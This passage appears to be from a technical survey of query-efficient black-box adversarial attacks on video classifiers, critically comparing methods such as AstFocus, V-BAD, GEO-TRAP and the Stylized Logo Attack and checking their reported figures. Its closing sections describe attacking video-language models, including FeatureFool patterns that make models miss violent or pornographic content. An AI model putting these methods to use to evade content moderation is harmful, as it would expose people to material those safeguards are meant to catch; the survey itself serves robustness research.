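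Both papers describe a perturbation confined to the selected pixels, but their pseudocode draws random directions for the final search without restricting them to those pixels. Unless those directions are masked, the first update would spread the perturbation over the whole clip. Anyone reimplementing either attack would also have to resolve this discrepancy.

### AstFocus: choosing again at every step

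The heuristic and sparse attacks choose their frames before the main search begins. AstFocus, which Wei, Wang and Yan (2023) introduced in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, makes a new choice before every PGD step. (The first author, Xingxing Wei, also worked on the heuristic attack, whose first author was Zhipeng Wei.)

AstFocus has a temporal agent that chooses frames and a spatial agent that chooses one 65×65-pixel patch in each frame. Both observe features that MobileNet V2, a small image network, extracts from the frames. The temporal agent also gets a summary of the whole clip, and the spatial agent gets the features of the patch it chose in the previous frame, which helps it follow an object. If the temporal agent chooses ten frames, their patches contain 126,750 values, about a fifth of the values in the example clip.

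In each iteration, NES estimates the gradient within the chosen patches from 60 queries, and the attack takes a PGD step. If the model still returns the correct label, both agents learn from the result. Their shared reward is based on

$$V=\exp\big(f_{\text{second}}-f_y\big),\qquad r=\frac{V_{t+1}-V_t}{V_t},$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class and $f_{\text{second}}$ that of its closest competitor. Take the picture of a cat whose top two scores move from 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.29. $V$ rises from 0.61 to 0.73, so the reward is 0.21. When $V$ exceeds 1, the competitor has overtaken the correct class. The paper assumes that the attacker sees only the top class and its score, but this reward also requires the second score.

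Each agent also has its own rewards. The spatial agent gets a higher reward for patches whose edges suggest a complete object. The temporal agent gets a higher reward for choosing close to ten frames and for frames that represent the whole clip well. The attacker can compute these rewards from the video without any queries.

AstFocus trains its agents from scratch on every clip, using queries that the attack makes anyway, so the reported query counts include the training. However, the agents have few chances to learn. At 60 queries per estimate, an attack that takes 2,227 queries updates them about 37 times.

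Wei and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on 20 HMDB-51 clips, with C3D as the target.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES and PGD on the whole clip | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
| Spatial agent only | 88.3% | 2,670 | 4.21 |
| Temporal agent only | 93.3% | 2,757 | 4.53 |
| Random frames and patches | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Both agents, shared reward only | 76.7% | 3,780 | 3.62 |
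| Both agents, all rewards | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |

Choosing frames and regions at random achieves 72% of the total saving in queries and 91% of the reduction in mean change. The perturbation is therefore less visible almost entirely because the attack alters only a small part of the clip at each step, whichever part it is. Trained agents save another 15% of the queries and succeed on the remaining clips.

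The two agents do worse than random choices when they learn only from the shared reward. The improvement comes from adding the rewards for objects, sparsity and representative frames, which don't depend on the target model. This only weakly supports the paper's explanation that the agents learn where to attack from the target's feedback. With so few updates per clip, general knowledge about videos may be more useful than that feedback.

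The paper doesn't explain why random selection saves queries, and the reason is unclear, since by the linear argument it should slow PGD down. The query count for the whole-clip attack is also doubtful. With the stated budget of 15,000 queries, failures on 26.7% of the clips would alone add 4,005 to the average, more than the 3,662 reported. Either this test had a smaller budget or some failures were counted as fewer than 15,000 queries.

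When Wei and colleagues raised the temporal agent's target number of frames, the attack needed slightly fewer queries, but the mean perturbation grew considerably. The setting of ten frames is therefore a compromise between using fewer queries and making the perturbation less visible.

On UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, AstFocus succeeded on 90% to 100% of clips in untargeted attacks against C3D, TSN, TSM and SlowFast, averaging 851 to 4,224 queries. Its targeted attacks succeeded on 74% to 100% of clips, averaging 7,319 to 13,970 queries with a limit of 30,000. In the same untargeted tests, the heuristic attack succeeded on 30% to 58% of clips and the 2021 sparse attack on 62% to 94%, although Wei and colleagues had to rebuild the sparse attack from its description.

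The AstFocus paper claims at least 10% fewer queries than the next-best attack in every test. On TSN with HMDB-51, however, AstFocus averaged 2,198 queries and V-BAD 2,373, a difference of 7%. V-BAD perturbs the whole clip, so selecting frames and regions isn't always a large advantage. AstFocus also did less well against a model defended by adversarial training, which reduced the attack's success rate on C3D with HMDB-51 from 92% to 60% and nearly doubled its average number of queries.

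### Smaller patches and a final clean-up

Ramesh Babu and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs also use a temporal and a spatial agent but don't estimate a gradient. Their attack adds random noise, blur or dead pixels at a fixed strength to the chosen patches, then queries the model to see the effect. Because it doesn't use NES, it doesn't need dozens of queries for each step.

The spatial agent first picks a large cell from a grid over the frame, then a small patch from a finer grid within that cell. If both grids had 16 cells, the agent would choose twice among 16 options instead of once among 256. It observes features of the current and preceding frames, again from MobileNet V2. It earns one reward for picking a large cell that contains an object and another for picking a small patch that contains movement. The temporal agent chooses which frames to include and earns rewards for choosing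 few frames and representative ones. The agents also share a reward for lowering the model's confidence in the correct class.

Once the model errs, the attack tries restoring the patches it has altered, starting with the least sensitive, and keeps each restoration if the model still errs. In the four-pixel image, if a step had changed all four pixels by 0.1, restoring $d$ would reduce the mean change by a quarter without affecting the loss. Each restoration takes a query to test, so this stage makes the perturbation less visible but uses more queries. The paper describes the reduction as large but gives no results without this stage.

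With noise as the distortion, the attack succeeded on 84% to 100% of clips and averaged 320 to 2,829 queries across four models and two datasets. The researchers don't report whether those averages include queries made during training. They trained on 70% of the videos, or about 9,300 clips for UCF-101 before they removed the misclassified ones. Even at 100 queries per clip, one pass would take several hundred thousand queries. If the averages exclude training queries, the attack is query-efficient only for someone who can train on the target model first or who has many clips to attack.

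Smaller patches consistently reduced the change to the video, but their effect on the number of queries varied. Patches of 5×5 pixels gave a smaller mean change than patches of 13×13 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Ramesh Babu and colleagues conclude that smaller patches need more queries, but this was true in only four of the eight. On SlowFast with HMDB-51, the average number of queries rose from 555 to 2,361, while on C3D it fell from 3,136 to 851.

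Using both agents instead of only the spatial one reduced the mean change by 17% and the number of queries by 19%, from 136 to 110. The paper doesn't identify the model or dataset used for this test, and 110 is lower than any average in its main results. The paper also doesn't test a version with random choices, so it doesn't show how much the agents' training contributes.

### One visible logo

*Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* describes the Stylized Logo Attack (SLA), which places the same visible logo in every frame, usually near a corner, where a viewer might take it for a channel's logo. The attack selects a region but not frames, and it needs the model's scores.

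SLA works in three stages:

1. It creates small pictures that the model assigns to the target class when they fill the frame. It starts from random colours and raises the target's score with a search much like Square Attack. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do.
2. An agent chooses a logo, one of these pictures as a style, and the logo's size and position. An image network redraws the logo in the chosen style, and the attack adds it to the clip.
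3. If the model still doesn't err, SLA changes random squares within the logo until it succeeds or reaches the query limit.

The agent makes five choices in sequence (two of them set the position), each based only on the earlier choices and not on the clip, and learns from the reward which combinations work. The reward rises as the target class becomes more probable or, in an untargeted attack, as the original class becomes less probable. It falls if the logo is large or far from a corner. The agent trains on the clip under attack, so the reported query counts include the queries used for training.

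On C3D with UCF-101, untargeted attacks succeeded on 96% of clips and averaged 3,314 queries, 783 of them in the first two stages. Those two stages were enough for 80% of clips. Targeted attacks succeeded on 65% of clips and averaged 9,288 queries, and the first two stages were enough for only 11%. Across C3D, I3D and four datasets, targeted success rates ranged from 33% to 76%. The query averages can't include every failed attack at the full budget of 300,000 queries, because the 35% of targeted attacks that failed would alone have raised the targeted average above 100,000.

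Preparing the styles saves queries only in targeted attacks. When random pictures replaced the prepared styles, targeted success fell from 65% to 31% and the average number of queries rose to 15,972. Untargeted attacks with random pictures needed 2,738 queries, fewer than the full method, and succeeded on 92% of clips.

The logo itself may contribute little to SLA's efficiency. Sparse-RS, which uses random search to find a patch of arbitrary colours, succeeded on 98% of clips in untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101. It needed an average of 214 queries, about a fifteenth of SLA's number. SLA did better on Kinetics-400, where it succeeded on 97% of clips, compared with 64% for Sparse-RS. It also did better in targeted attacks on UCF-101. Both patches covered about 5% of the frame area on UCF-101, but the Sparse-RS patch is much easier to recognise as tampering.

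The mean change is a poor measure of what a viewer would notice in an attack like this, so the researchers also asked people to rate how hard it was to notice something wrong, from 1 to 5 (very hard). Logos scored 4.2 near a corner and 2.7 in the centre. In a separate comparison with the original clips, more than half of the altered videos got the highest rating for preserving the meaning.

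## How the attacks compare under matched conditions

The query counts reported so far run from 22 to several million, and most can't be compared directly, so the table below lists each attack's conditions instead of its query count. The unknowns are for a 224×224 colour image (150,528 values) or the 16-frame example clip (602,112 values). The last three columns describe a typical test from the attack's own paper, except that the settings for Bandits and SimBA-DCT come from the Square Attack comparison.

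| Attack | Output seen | Search rule | Unknowns | Goal | Bound | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All probabilities | One slope at a time | 3,072 | Untargeted | None, minimises l2 | 384,000 |
| NES | All probabilities | Random directions | 150,528 | Targeted | l∞, 0.05 | 1,000,000 |
| Bandits | Scores | Running guess | About 4,200 | Untargeted | l∞, 0.05 | 10,000 |
| SimBA-DCT | Correct class's score | Accept or reject waves | 2,352 at first | Untargeted | l2, 5 | 10,000 |
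| Square Attack | Scores | Random search | 150,528 signs | Untargeted | l∞, 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Sign-OPT | Label | Turn a direction | 150,528 | Either | None, minimises l2 | Attacker's choice |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Boundary normal | 150,528 | Either | None, minimises l2 or l∞ | Attacker's choice |
| V-BAD | Top class and score | NES on patches | 1,024 | Either | l∞, 0.05 | 300,000 |
| Motion-Excited Sampler | Top two logits | Bandits, motion noise | Up to 2,352 per draw | Untargeted | l∞, 0.03 | 60,000 |
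| GEO-TRAP | Scores | Bandits, moved noise | 37,680 per draw | Untargeted | l∞, 0.039 | 60,000 |
| AstFocus | Top class and score (though its reward also uses the second score) | NES on chosen patches | 126,750 per step | Untargeted | l∞ | 15,000 |
| STDE | Label | Evolution of rectangles | 80 | Untargeted | None, minimises area | 10,000 |
| TenAd | Label | Turn four lists | 243 | Untargeted | None | – |

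A column of query counts would mostly reflect the attack conditions listed in the other columns. On Inception v3, for example, NES took a median of 11,550 queries to force a chosen class, while Square Attack took 24 to cause any misclassification. Label-only attacks have no natural query count, because the attacker decides when to stop. V-BAD and the Motion-Excited Sampler both attack video under an l∞ bound, but V-BAD's published averages leave out failures, while the Motion-Excited Sampler's count each failure as 60,000 queries.

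### Four image attacks under the same rules

Wang ran four untargeted attacks (NES, ZO-signSGD, Bandits and Square Attack) on the same three networks, with 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. ZO-signSGD is closely related to NES, and both update the image using the signs of an estimated gradient.

The published averages must exclude failures, because Wang's average of 927 queries for ZO-signSGD on Inception v3 is too low to include them. The attack failed on 10.6% of images, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries would bring the average to at least 1,060. The table therefore gives the failure rate, the published average, and an average recalculated with failures counted this way.

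| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 13.2%; 1,763; 2,850 | 8.7%; 1,335; 2,089 | 6.5%; 918; 1,508 |
| ZO-signSGD | 10.6%; 927; 1,889 | 7.8%; 887; 1,598 | 2.2%; 687; 892 |
| Bandits | 8.4%; 1,339; 2,067 | 3.4%; 854; 1,165 | 4.6%; 596; 1,029 |
| Square Attack | 0.5%; 217; 266 | 0.0%; 78; 78 | 0.0%; 31; 31 |

Square Attack needs the fewest queries whether or not failed attacks are counted. When they are, the next-best attack needs 7 to 29 times as many queries. On VGG-16, Bandits has a lower published average than ZO-signSGD, but ZO-signSGD has the lower average when failures are included.

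Andriushchenko and colleagues had used the same bound, budget and types of network as Wang's test, so the two tests can be compared. Their averages for Square Attack agree to within about 10% on every network, but Bandits failed about 2.4 times as often in Wang's test. This may be because Andriushchenko and colleagues had corrected an error in the Bandits code. A baseline's results can therefore depend heavily on who ran it, even when the stated conditions match.

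Wang also tried to improve Square Attack by changing several squares per query. Changing sixteen at a time roughly doubled the average number of queries on Inception v3, from 218 to 431. Changing when the squares shrink made a much smaller difference, and no schedule was best on all three networks.

### The 2025 comparison of video attacks

The widest comparison of video attacks covered here is a table by Ramesh Babu and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs, which compares their attack with seven older ones on four models and two datasets. The table below gives the average number of queries and the success rate for five of these attacks. The last column is for the version of their attack that adds random noise.

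| Model and dataset | V-BAD | Motion-Excited Sampler | GEO-TRAP | AstFocus | Hewlett Packard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM, HMDB-51 | 1,818; 92% | 3,911; 90% | 3,164; 92% | 1,529; 100% | 802; 88% |
| TSM, UCF-101 | 2,803; 84% | 5,187; 83% | 3,782; 88% | 1,138; 96% | 865; 84% |
| TSN, HMDB-51 | 2,373; 90% | 3,667; 88% | 3,392; 88% | 2,198; 96% | 948; 94% |
| TSN, UCF-101 | 2,450; 84% | 4,744; 78% | 3,782; 75% | 2,015; 99% | 886; 94% |
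| C3D, HMDB-51 | 4,107; 78% | 6,491; 68% | 5,082; 84% | 3,628; 92% | 320; 100% |
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4,890; 75% | 8,132; 62% | 7,045; 75% | 4,224; 90% | 2,829; 96% |
| SlowFast, HMDB-51 | 5,442; 72% | 6,553; 74% | 5,741; 78% | 2,295; 96% | 359; 97% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 4,089; 77% | 5,166; 77% | 4,334; 84% | 1,435; 93% | 852; 86% |

The older attacks' rows almost certainly come from the 2023 AstFocus paper by Wei, Wang and Yan. That paper reports the same average query counts on TSN with HMDB-51, 2,198 for AstFocus and 2,373 for V-BAD, and the same highest AstFocus average, 4,224. Its budget of 15,000 queries would also explain why the heuristic attack averages 14,160 in a table with a stated limit of 10,000.

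On HMDB-51, all 28 success rates that the table lists for AstFocus and the six attacks in its likely source are even numbers, which is what a test on 50 clips would produce. The Hewlett Packard attack has odd rates such as 83% and 97%, so its test must have used a different number of clips.

The averages in the Hewlett Packard rows also leave out failures or count them at less than the full budget. On TSM with HMDB-51, the noise version failed on 12% of clips. At 10,000 queries each, those failures alone would contribute 1,200 queries to the average, but the reported average is 802. If every failure in the last two columns counts as 10,000 queries, AstFocus moves ahead on TSM with both datasets and, narrowly, on SlowFast with UCF-101. The Hewlett Packard attack keeps its lead in the other five tests, by a wide margin on C3D with HMDB-51.

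The two attacks also change the video differently. The Hewlett Packard attack has a low mean change because it leaves most of the clip unaltered. Ramesh Babu and colleagues set its noise variance to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise shifts an altered value by about 14 levels on average, on the 0 to 255 scale. V-BAD's usual l∞ bound allows a shift of at most 13 levels, so it would rule out much of this noise.

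### Why V-BAD beats GEO-TRAP in this table

V-BAD needs fewer queries than GEO-TRAP in all eight tests. This is hard to reconcile with the original papers, in which GEO-TRAP needed fewer queries than the Motion-Excited Sampler, which in turn needed fewer than V-BAD.

The treatment of failures may be part of the answer. The older attacks' averages also seem to exclude them. On TSN with UCF-101, V-BAD averages 2,450 queries. If that average included failures at 15,000 queries each, they would account for 2,400 of it, and each success would have taken only about 60 queries, barely more than one of V-BAD's 48-query steps.

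On TSM with UCF-101, V-BAD averages 2,803 queries with 84% success, and GEO-TRAP averages 3,782 with 88%. If each failure is counted as 15,000 queries, the averages rise to about 4,750 and 5,130, so V-BAD still uses fewer. If each failure is counted as 60,000, the budget in GEO-TRAP's tests, they rise to about 11,950 and 10,530, and GEO-TRAP uses fewer. The order changes at roughly 24,300 queries per failure. This calculation keeps the success rates fixed, although both attacks would presumably succeed on more clips with more queries.

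Different query budgets and ways of counting failures can't explain all of the discrepancy, though. In its own test on SlowFast with UCF-101, GEO-TRAP averaged 1,547 queries, with each failure counted as 60,000. At most 10.3% of the clips can have needed more than 15,000 queries, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 1,547. GEO-TRAP should therefore have succeeded on at least 89.7% of clips within 15,000 queries, compared with 84% in the table, and its average should have been much lower than the table's 4,334.

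The remaining difference must come from the clips, the trained models, the perturbation bound or the attack settings. The loss may be one cause. The Motion-Excited Sampler lowers the margin between the top two logits, and GEO-TRAP mostly shares its settings. In one test, the Motion-Excited Sampler needed almost twice as many queries when it used probabilities instead of logits. The AstFocus paper assumes an attacker who sees only the top class and its score. If the rerun imposed that restriction on every attack, it would have hurt GEO-TRAP and the Motion-Excited Sampler but not V-BAD, which needs only that information.

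### Repeated numbers

Some entries in the table look like copying errors. On HMDB-51, the three versions of the Hewlett Packard attack have mean changes of 0.835, 1.824 and 1.016 levels on both TSM and C3D. The query counts and success rates differ between the two models, so the results can't be from the same runs.

It isn't clear which set is wrong. On UCF-101, the mean changes on C3D are 2.5 to 3.9 times those on TSM, which makes the low C3D values on HMDB-51 look suspicious. But in a separate test of patch sizes on HMDB-51, the two models had similar mean changes, 1.22 on C3D and 1.32 on TSM with the larger patches.

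On UCF-101, GEO-TRAP has the same reported average of 3,782 queries against TSM and TSN, although its success rate is 88% on TSM and 75% on TSN. The matching averages may be a coincidence, or one may be a misprint. If the TSM figure is the misprint, the comparison with V-BAD on that model is unreliable.

The table lists one sparse attack twice, as "Sparse" and "SVAL", and cites the same 2022 paper by Xingxing Wei, Yan and Li for both. On C3D with UCF-101, the success rate is 42% under the first name and 63% under the second. The lower figure probably comes from a rerun by other researchers and the higher one from the original paper. The difference of 21 percentage points is larger than most of the gaps between competing attacks.

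### Robust image classifiers

All these comparisons use undefended models, but Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. They used 5,000 images, an l∞ bound of 4/255 and 1,000 queries for each of two purely query-based attacks, Square Attack and SignFlip. SignFlip uses only predicted labels and flips the signs of randomly chosen parts of the perturbation.

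The tests also included BASES, which runs a white-box attack on ten surrogate models and uses the target's outputs to set each surrogate's weight. The table gives success rates, with the mostly white-box AutoAttack for comparison. The first three networks had standard adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The last two also had extensive data augmentation and pretraining.

| Defended model | Square Attack | SignFlip | BASES | AutoAttack |
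|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 15.1% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 42.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 26.0% |

Square Attack is the strongest of the three black-box attacks on every model, but it succeeds only about a third as often as AutoAttack. Many of the images on which it failed therefore have adversarial examples within the bound. Square Attack might find some of them with more queries, since the 1,000 allowed here is a tenth of the number allowed in its original ImageNet tests.

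These models are far easier to attack after standard training. On an undefended ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images at the same bound. Square Attack's corresponding rate is uncertain because the paper reports 79% for two different settings, one of which uses a bound of 16/255 and twice as many queries. However, the paper's text states that the success rate at 4/255 is above 40%.

An attacker who suspects a defence can improve BASES by using robust surrogates. These raised its success rate on Swin-L from 1.3% to 12.6%, which is higher than Square Attack's. But they lowered its success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%, so they can make the attack much weaker if the target has no defence.

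A model that ranks high against AutoAttack can rank lower against these attacks. The second-ranked model combines a robust network with an undefended one, and BASES fooled it on 4.8% of images, nearly four times as often as Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the undefended part resembles the ordinary surrogates.

### Noisy answers and repeated queries

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, while other defences are designed to make its outputs less useful to an attacker. The simplest of these adds random noise to the model's scores. How much the noise hinders an attack depends on the size of the change in score the attack needs to measure.

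Suppose each loss measured for the four-pixel image has a random error of about 0.01. When NES changes the pixels by 0.001 along its better direction, the true loss differs by 0.007 between its two queries, but the errors typically shift the measured difference by 0.014. Halving this error by averaging takes four times as many queries, so reducing it to a tenth of the true difference would take about 400 repeats of each query. Changing the pixels by 0.01 instead would increase the true difference to 0.07 without any repeats. Square Attack's first accepted move in the same example lowers the loss by 0.4, so noise of this size hardly affects it.

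Noise that never changes the top label has no effect on label-only attacks. To disrupt them, the defender has to randomise the input or the model's internal features, which can also make the model misclassify ordinary images. In their review of earlier work, Djilani and colleagues say that Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found randomising internal features more effective than randomising inputs, with little loss of accuracy.

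In the same review, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) report that preprocessing, such as resizing or compression, also made attacks about seven times less effective if the attacker ignored it. They report that attacks designed to account for preprocessing overcame it easily.

A service can also look for signs of an attack, because query-based attacks send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one input, which few ordinary users would do. The service could store a compact fingerprint of each recent query and block an account, or return false answers, when too many fingerprints nearly match. An attacker might respond by spreading the queries over many accounts or by shifting and cropping each picture, though shifting and cropping would also disturb the measured loss.

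A defender that blocks similar queries must set the similarity threshold carefully on video, because legitimate users may also submit similar clips cut from the same recording. The query budgets in the attack papers are for models that don't block queries this way.

### Attacks on a video anomaly detector

*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) tested NES and Bandits on a defended video model with a different task, anomaly detection. The model scores each part of a surveillance video for events such as accidents or violence, and the attacker tries to raise the scores of normal parts and lower those of anomalous ones.

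FrameShield splits a video into 16-frame chunks and scores each separately. If an attacker sees all the scores, one query can test a different direction in every chunk, so two queries on a 160-frame video could measure ten slopes, one per chunk. An action classifier usually returns only one useful loss value per query.

To defend the detector, the researchers used adversarial training on individual chunks. Most of their training videos had only one label for the whole video, so they first had the model label the chunks. They also distorted a moving region in normal footage to create artificial anomalies whose positions they knew exactly.

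The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 50%. The cells below give the AUROC over all test videos, then over the anomalous videos alone, for three datasets of real-world footage.

| Attack on FrameShield | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1%; 50.9% | 80.2%; 60.1% | 78.9%; 64.4% |
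| NES | 84.2%; 44.5% | 79.8%; 58.1% | 78.4%; 64.1% |
| Bandits | 83.5%; 43.9% | 79.3%; 57.7% | 77.9%; 63.8% |
| White-box PGD, 1,000 steps | 77.2%; 30.0% | 78.7%; 53.4% | 76.2%; 60.2% |

The query-based attacks lower the overall AUROC by at most 1.6 points. On anomalous videos in TAD, a traffic dataset, Bandits lowers AUROC by 7 points, from a score already close to chance. Bandits does slightly more damage than NES on every dataset.

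These small losses are weak evidence for the defence, because Nafez and colleagues give no query budget and didn't run the same two attacks on an undefended detector. White-box PGD is a better test. It reduced the TAD score of the same model without adversarial training from 93.4% to 7.4%, while the defended model still scored 77.2%.

The perturbation bound is also only 0.5/255, or half of one level, which is too small a change for an ordinary video file to store. Training with bounds of 1/255 and 2/255 reduced the detector's performance to near guessing, even without an attack. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform at the bounds of 8 to 13 levels used in most video attack papers.

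### Video transformers

There are still few query-based attack results on video transformers. VCR-Bench includes several of these models but doesn't separate Square Attack results from those of the other attacks. FrameShield's video encoder, X-CLIP, is also a video transformer, but the NES and Bandits results cover only its defended version.

Djilani and colleagues tested Square Attack on a transformer (Swin-L) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L), both image models with the same type of defence. Its success rates on the two differ by only 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that Square Attack doesn't depend on convolutional filters, at least on defended image models.

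### When the answer is text

A video-language model takes a clip and a question and generates an answer. It usually samples a small number of frames, converts them into input for a language model, and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A query can therefore return several kinds of information.

If the question is "Is there any violence in this video?", the answer works as a label. If the service also returns token probabilities, the attacker can use the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the adversarial loss, and any score-based attack applies. For a longer target answer $Y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_K$, the corresponding quantity is

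$$\log p(Y\mid x,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log p(y_t\mid x,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the clip and $q$ the question. Computing it requires the probability of each target token given the ones before it, even if the model would have written something else.

A service that returns only text gives the attacker much less information. The attacker could ask the question several times and count how often the model answers that there is no violence, similar to how label-only NES counts labels on noisy copies of an image. But each estimate of the loss then takes many queries, and the wording of the answer may vary even when the video doesn't change.

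Frame sampling also weakens attacks that alter only a few frames. If a model samples 12 of a clip's 300 frames and the attacker has changed ten frames at random, the sample will include none of the changed frames about two times in three.

Nafez and colleagues used the log-probability approach in a white-box attack on Holmes-VAU and LAVAD, two anomaly detectors that rely on written descriptions. They pushed the models towards a sentence reporting a car accident for normal videos, and towards one saying everything was normal for anomalous videos. On the ShanghaiTech dataset, AUROC fell from 95.6% to 16.0% for Holmes-VAU and from 91.0% to 21.4% for LAVAD. These results show that small changes can mislead both models, but they don't show how many queries a black-box attack would need to find such changes, because this attack used exact gradients.

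### FeatureFool: no queries at all

*FeatureFool* (2025) never queries the target, so it avoids the problem of reading text. The attacker finds the frame with the most motion in an unrelated video and uses a pretrained C3D or I3D network to compute which parts of that frame most affect the network's prediction. The attacker then turns the result into a faint pattern and adds it to every frame of the clip being attacked, so it doesn't matter which frames the target samples.

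Against C3D and I3D, the attack succeeded on 70% to 74% of clips from the three usual action datasets, with 100 clips from each. In these tests, the pattern came from a network with the same architecture and training dataset as the target. When the pattern came from C3D and the target was I3D, or the reverse, success fell to between 64% and 68%, which is a fairer estimate for an attacker who doesn't know the target. Success on UCF-101 also fell when the attack used a random frame instead of the one with the most motion, from 70% to 53% against C3D and from 74% to 57% against I3D.

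The altered clips typically differ from the originals by 8 to 9.5 levels per pixel value, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios. The attack therefore saves queries without needing unusually large changes.

*FeatureFool*'s comparison with Sparse-RS is much less informative. *FeatureFool* allowed Sparse-RS only one query, and Sparse-RS succeeded on 62% of UCF-101 clips on C3D. In the Stylized Logo Attack comparison, Sparse-RS averaged 214 queries and succeeded on 98%. Its patches also covered only about 5% of the frame in the logo study, while the signal-to-noise ratio in *FeatureFool*'s test would require Sparse-RS to alter at least 37% of the pixel values.

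The tests on video-language models used 60 clips, 40 showing violence or crime and 20 showing pornography. An attack counted as successful if the model failed to identify the harmful content. *FeatureFool* reports success against VideoLLaMA2 on 77.5% of the violent or criminal clips and 75% of the pornographic ones, and against ShareGPT4Video on 72.5% and 70%. The four older attacks in the comparison had success rates between 7.5% and 44%.

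Some of the older attacks' figures don't fit the stated number of clips. A rate of 24.5% would mean 9.8 clips out of 40, and 44% would mean 8.8 out of 20. The figures might be averages over several runs, but the mismatch needs an explanation before anyone relies on the size of the gap between attacks.

The results table also omits how often the two models miss harmful content in unaltered clips. If a model already missed it in 30% of them, a 75% success rate would mean the pattern changed the answer on only about 45% of the clips.
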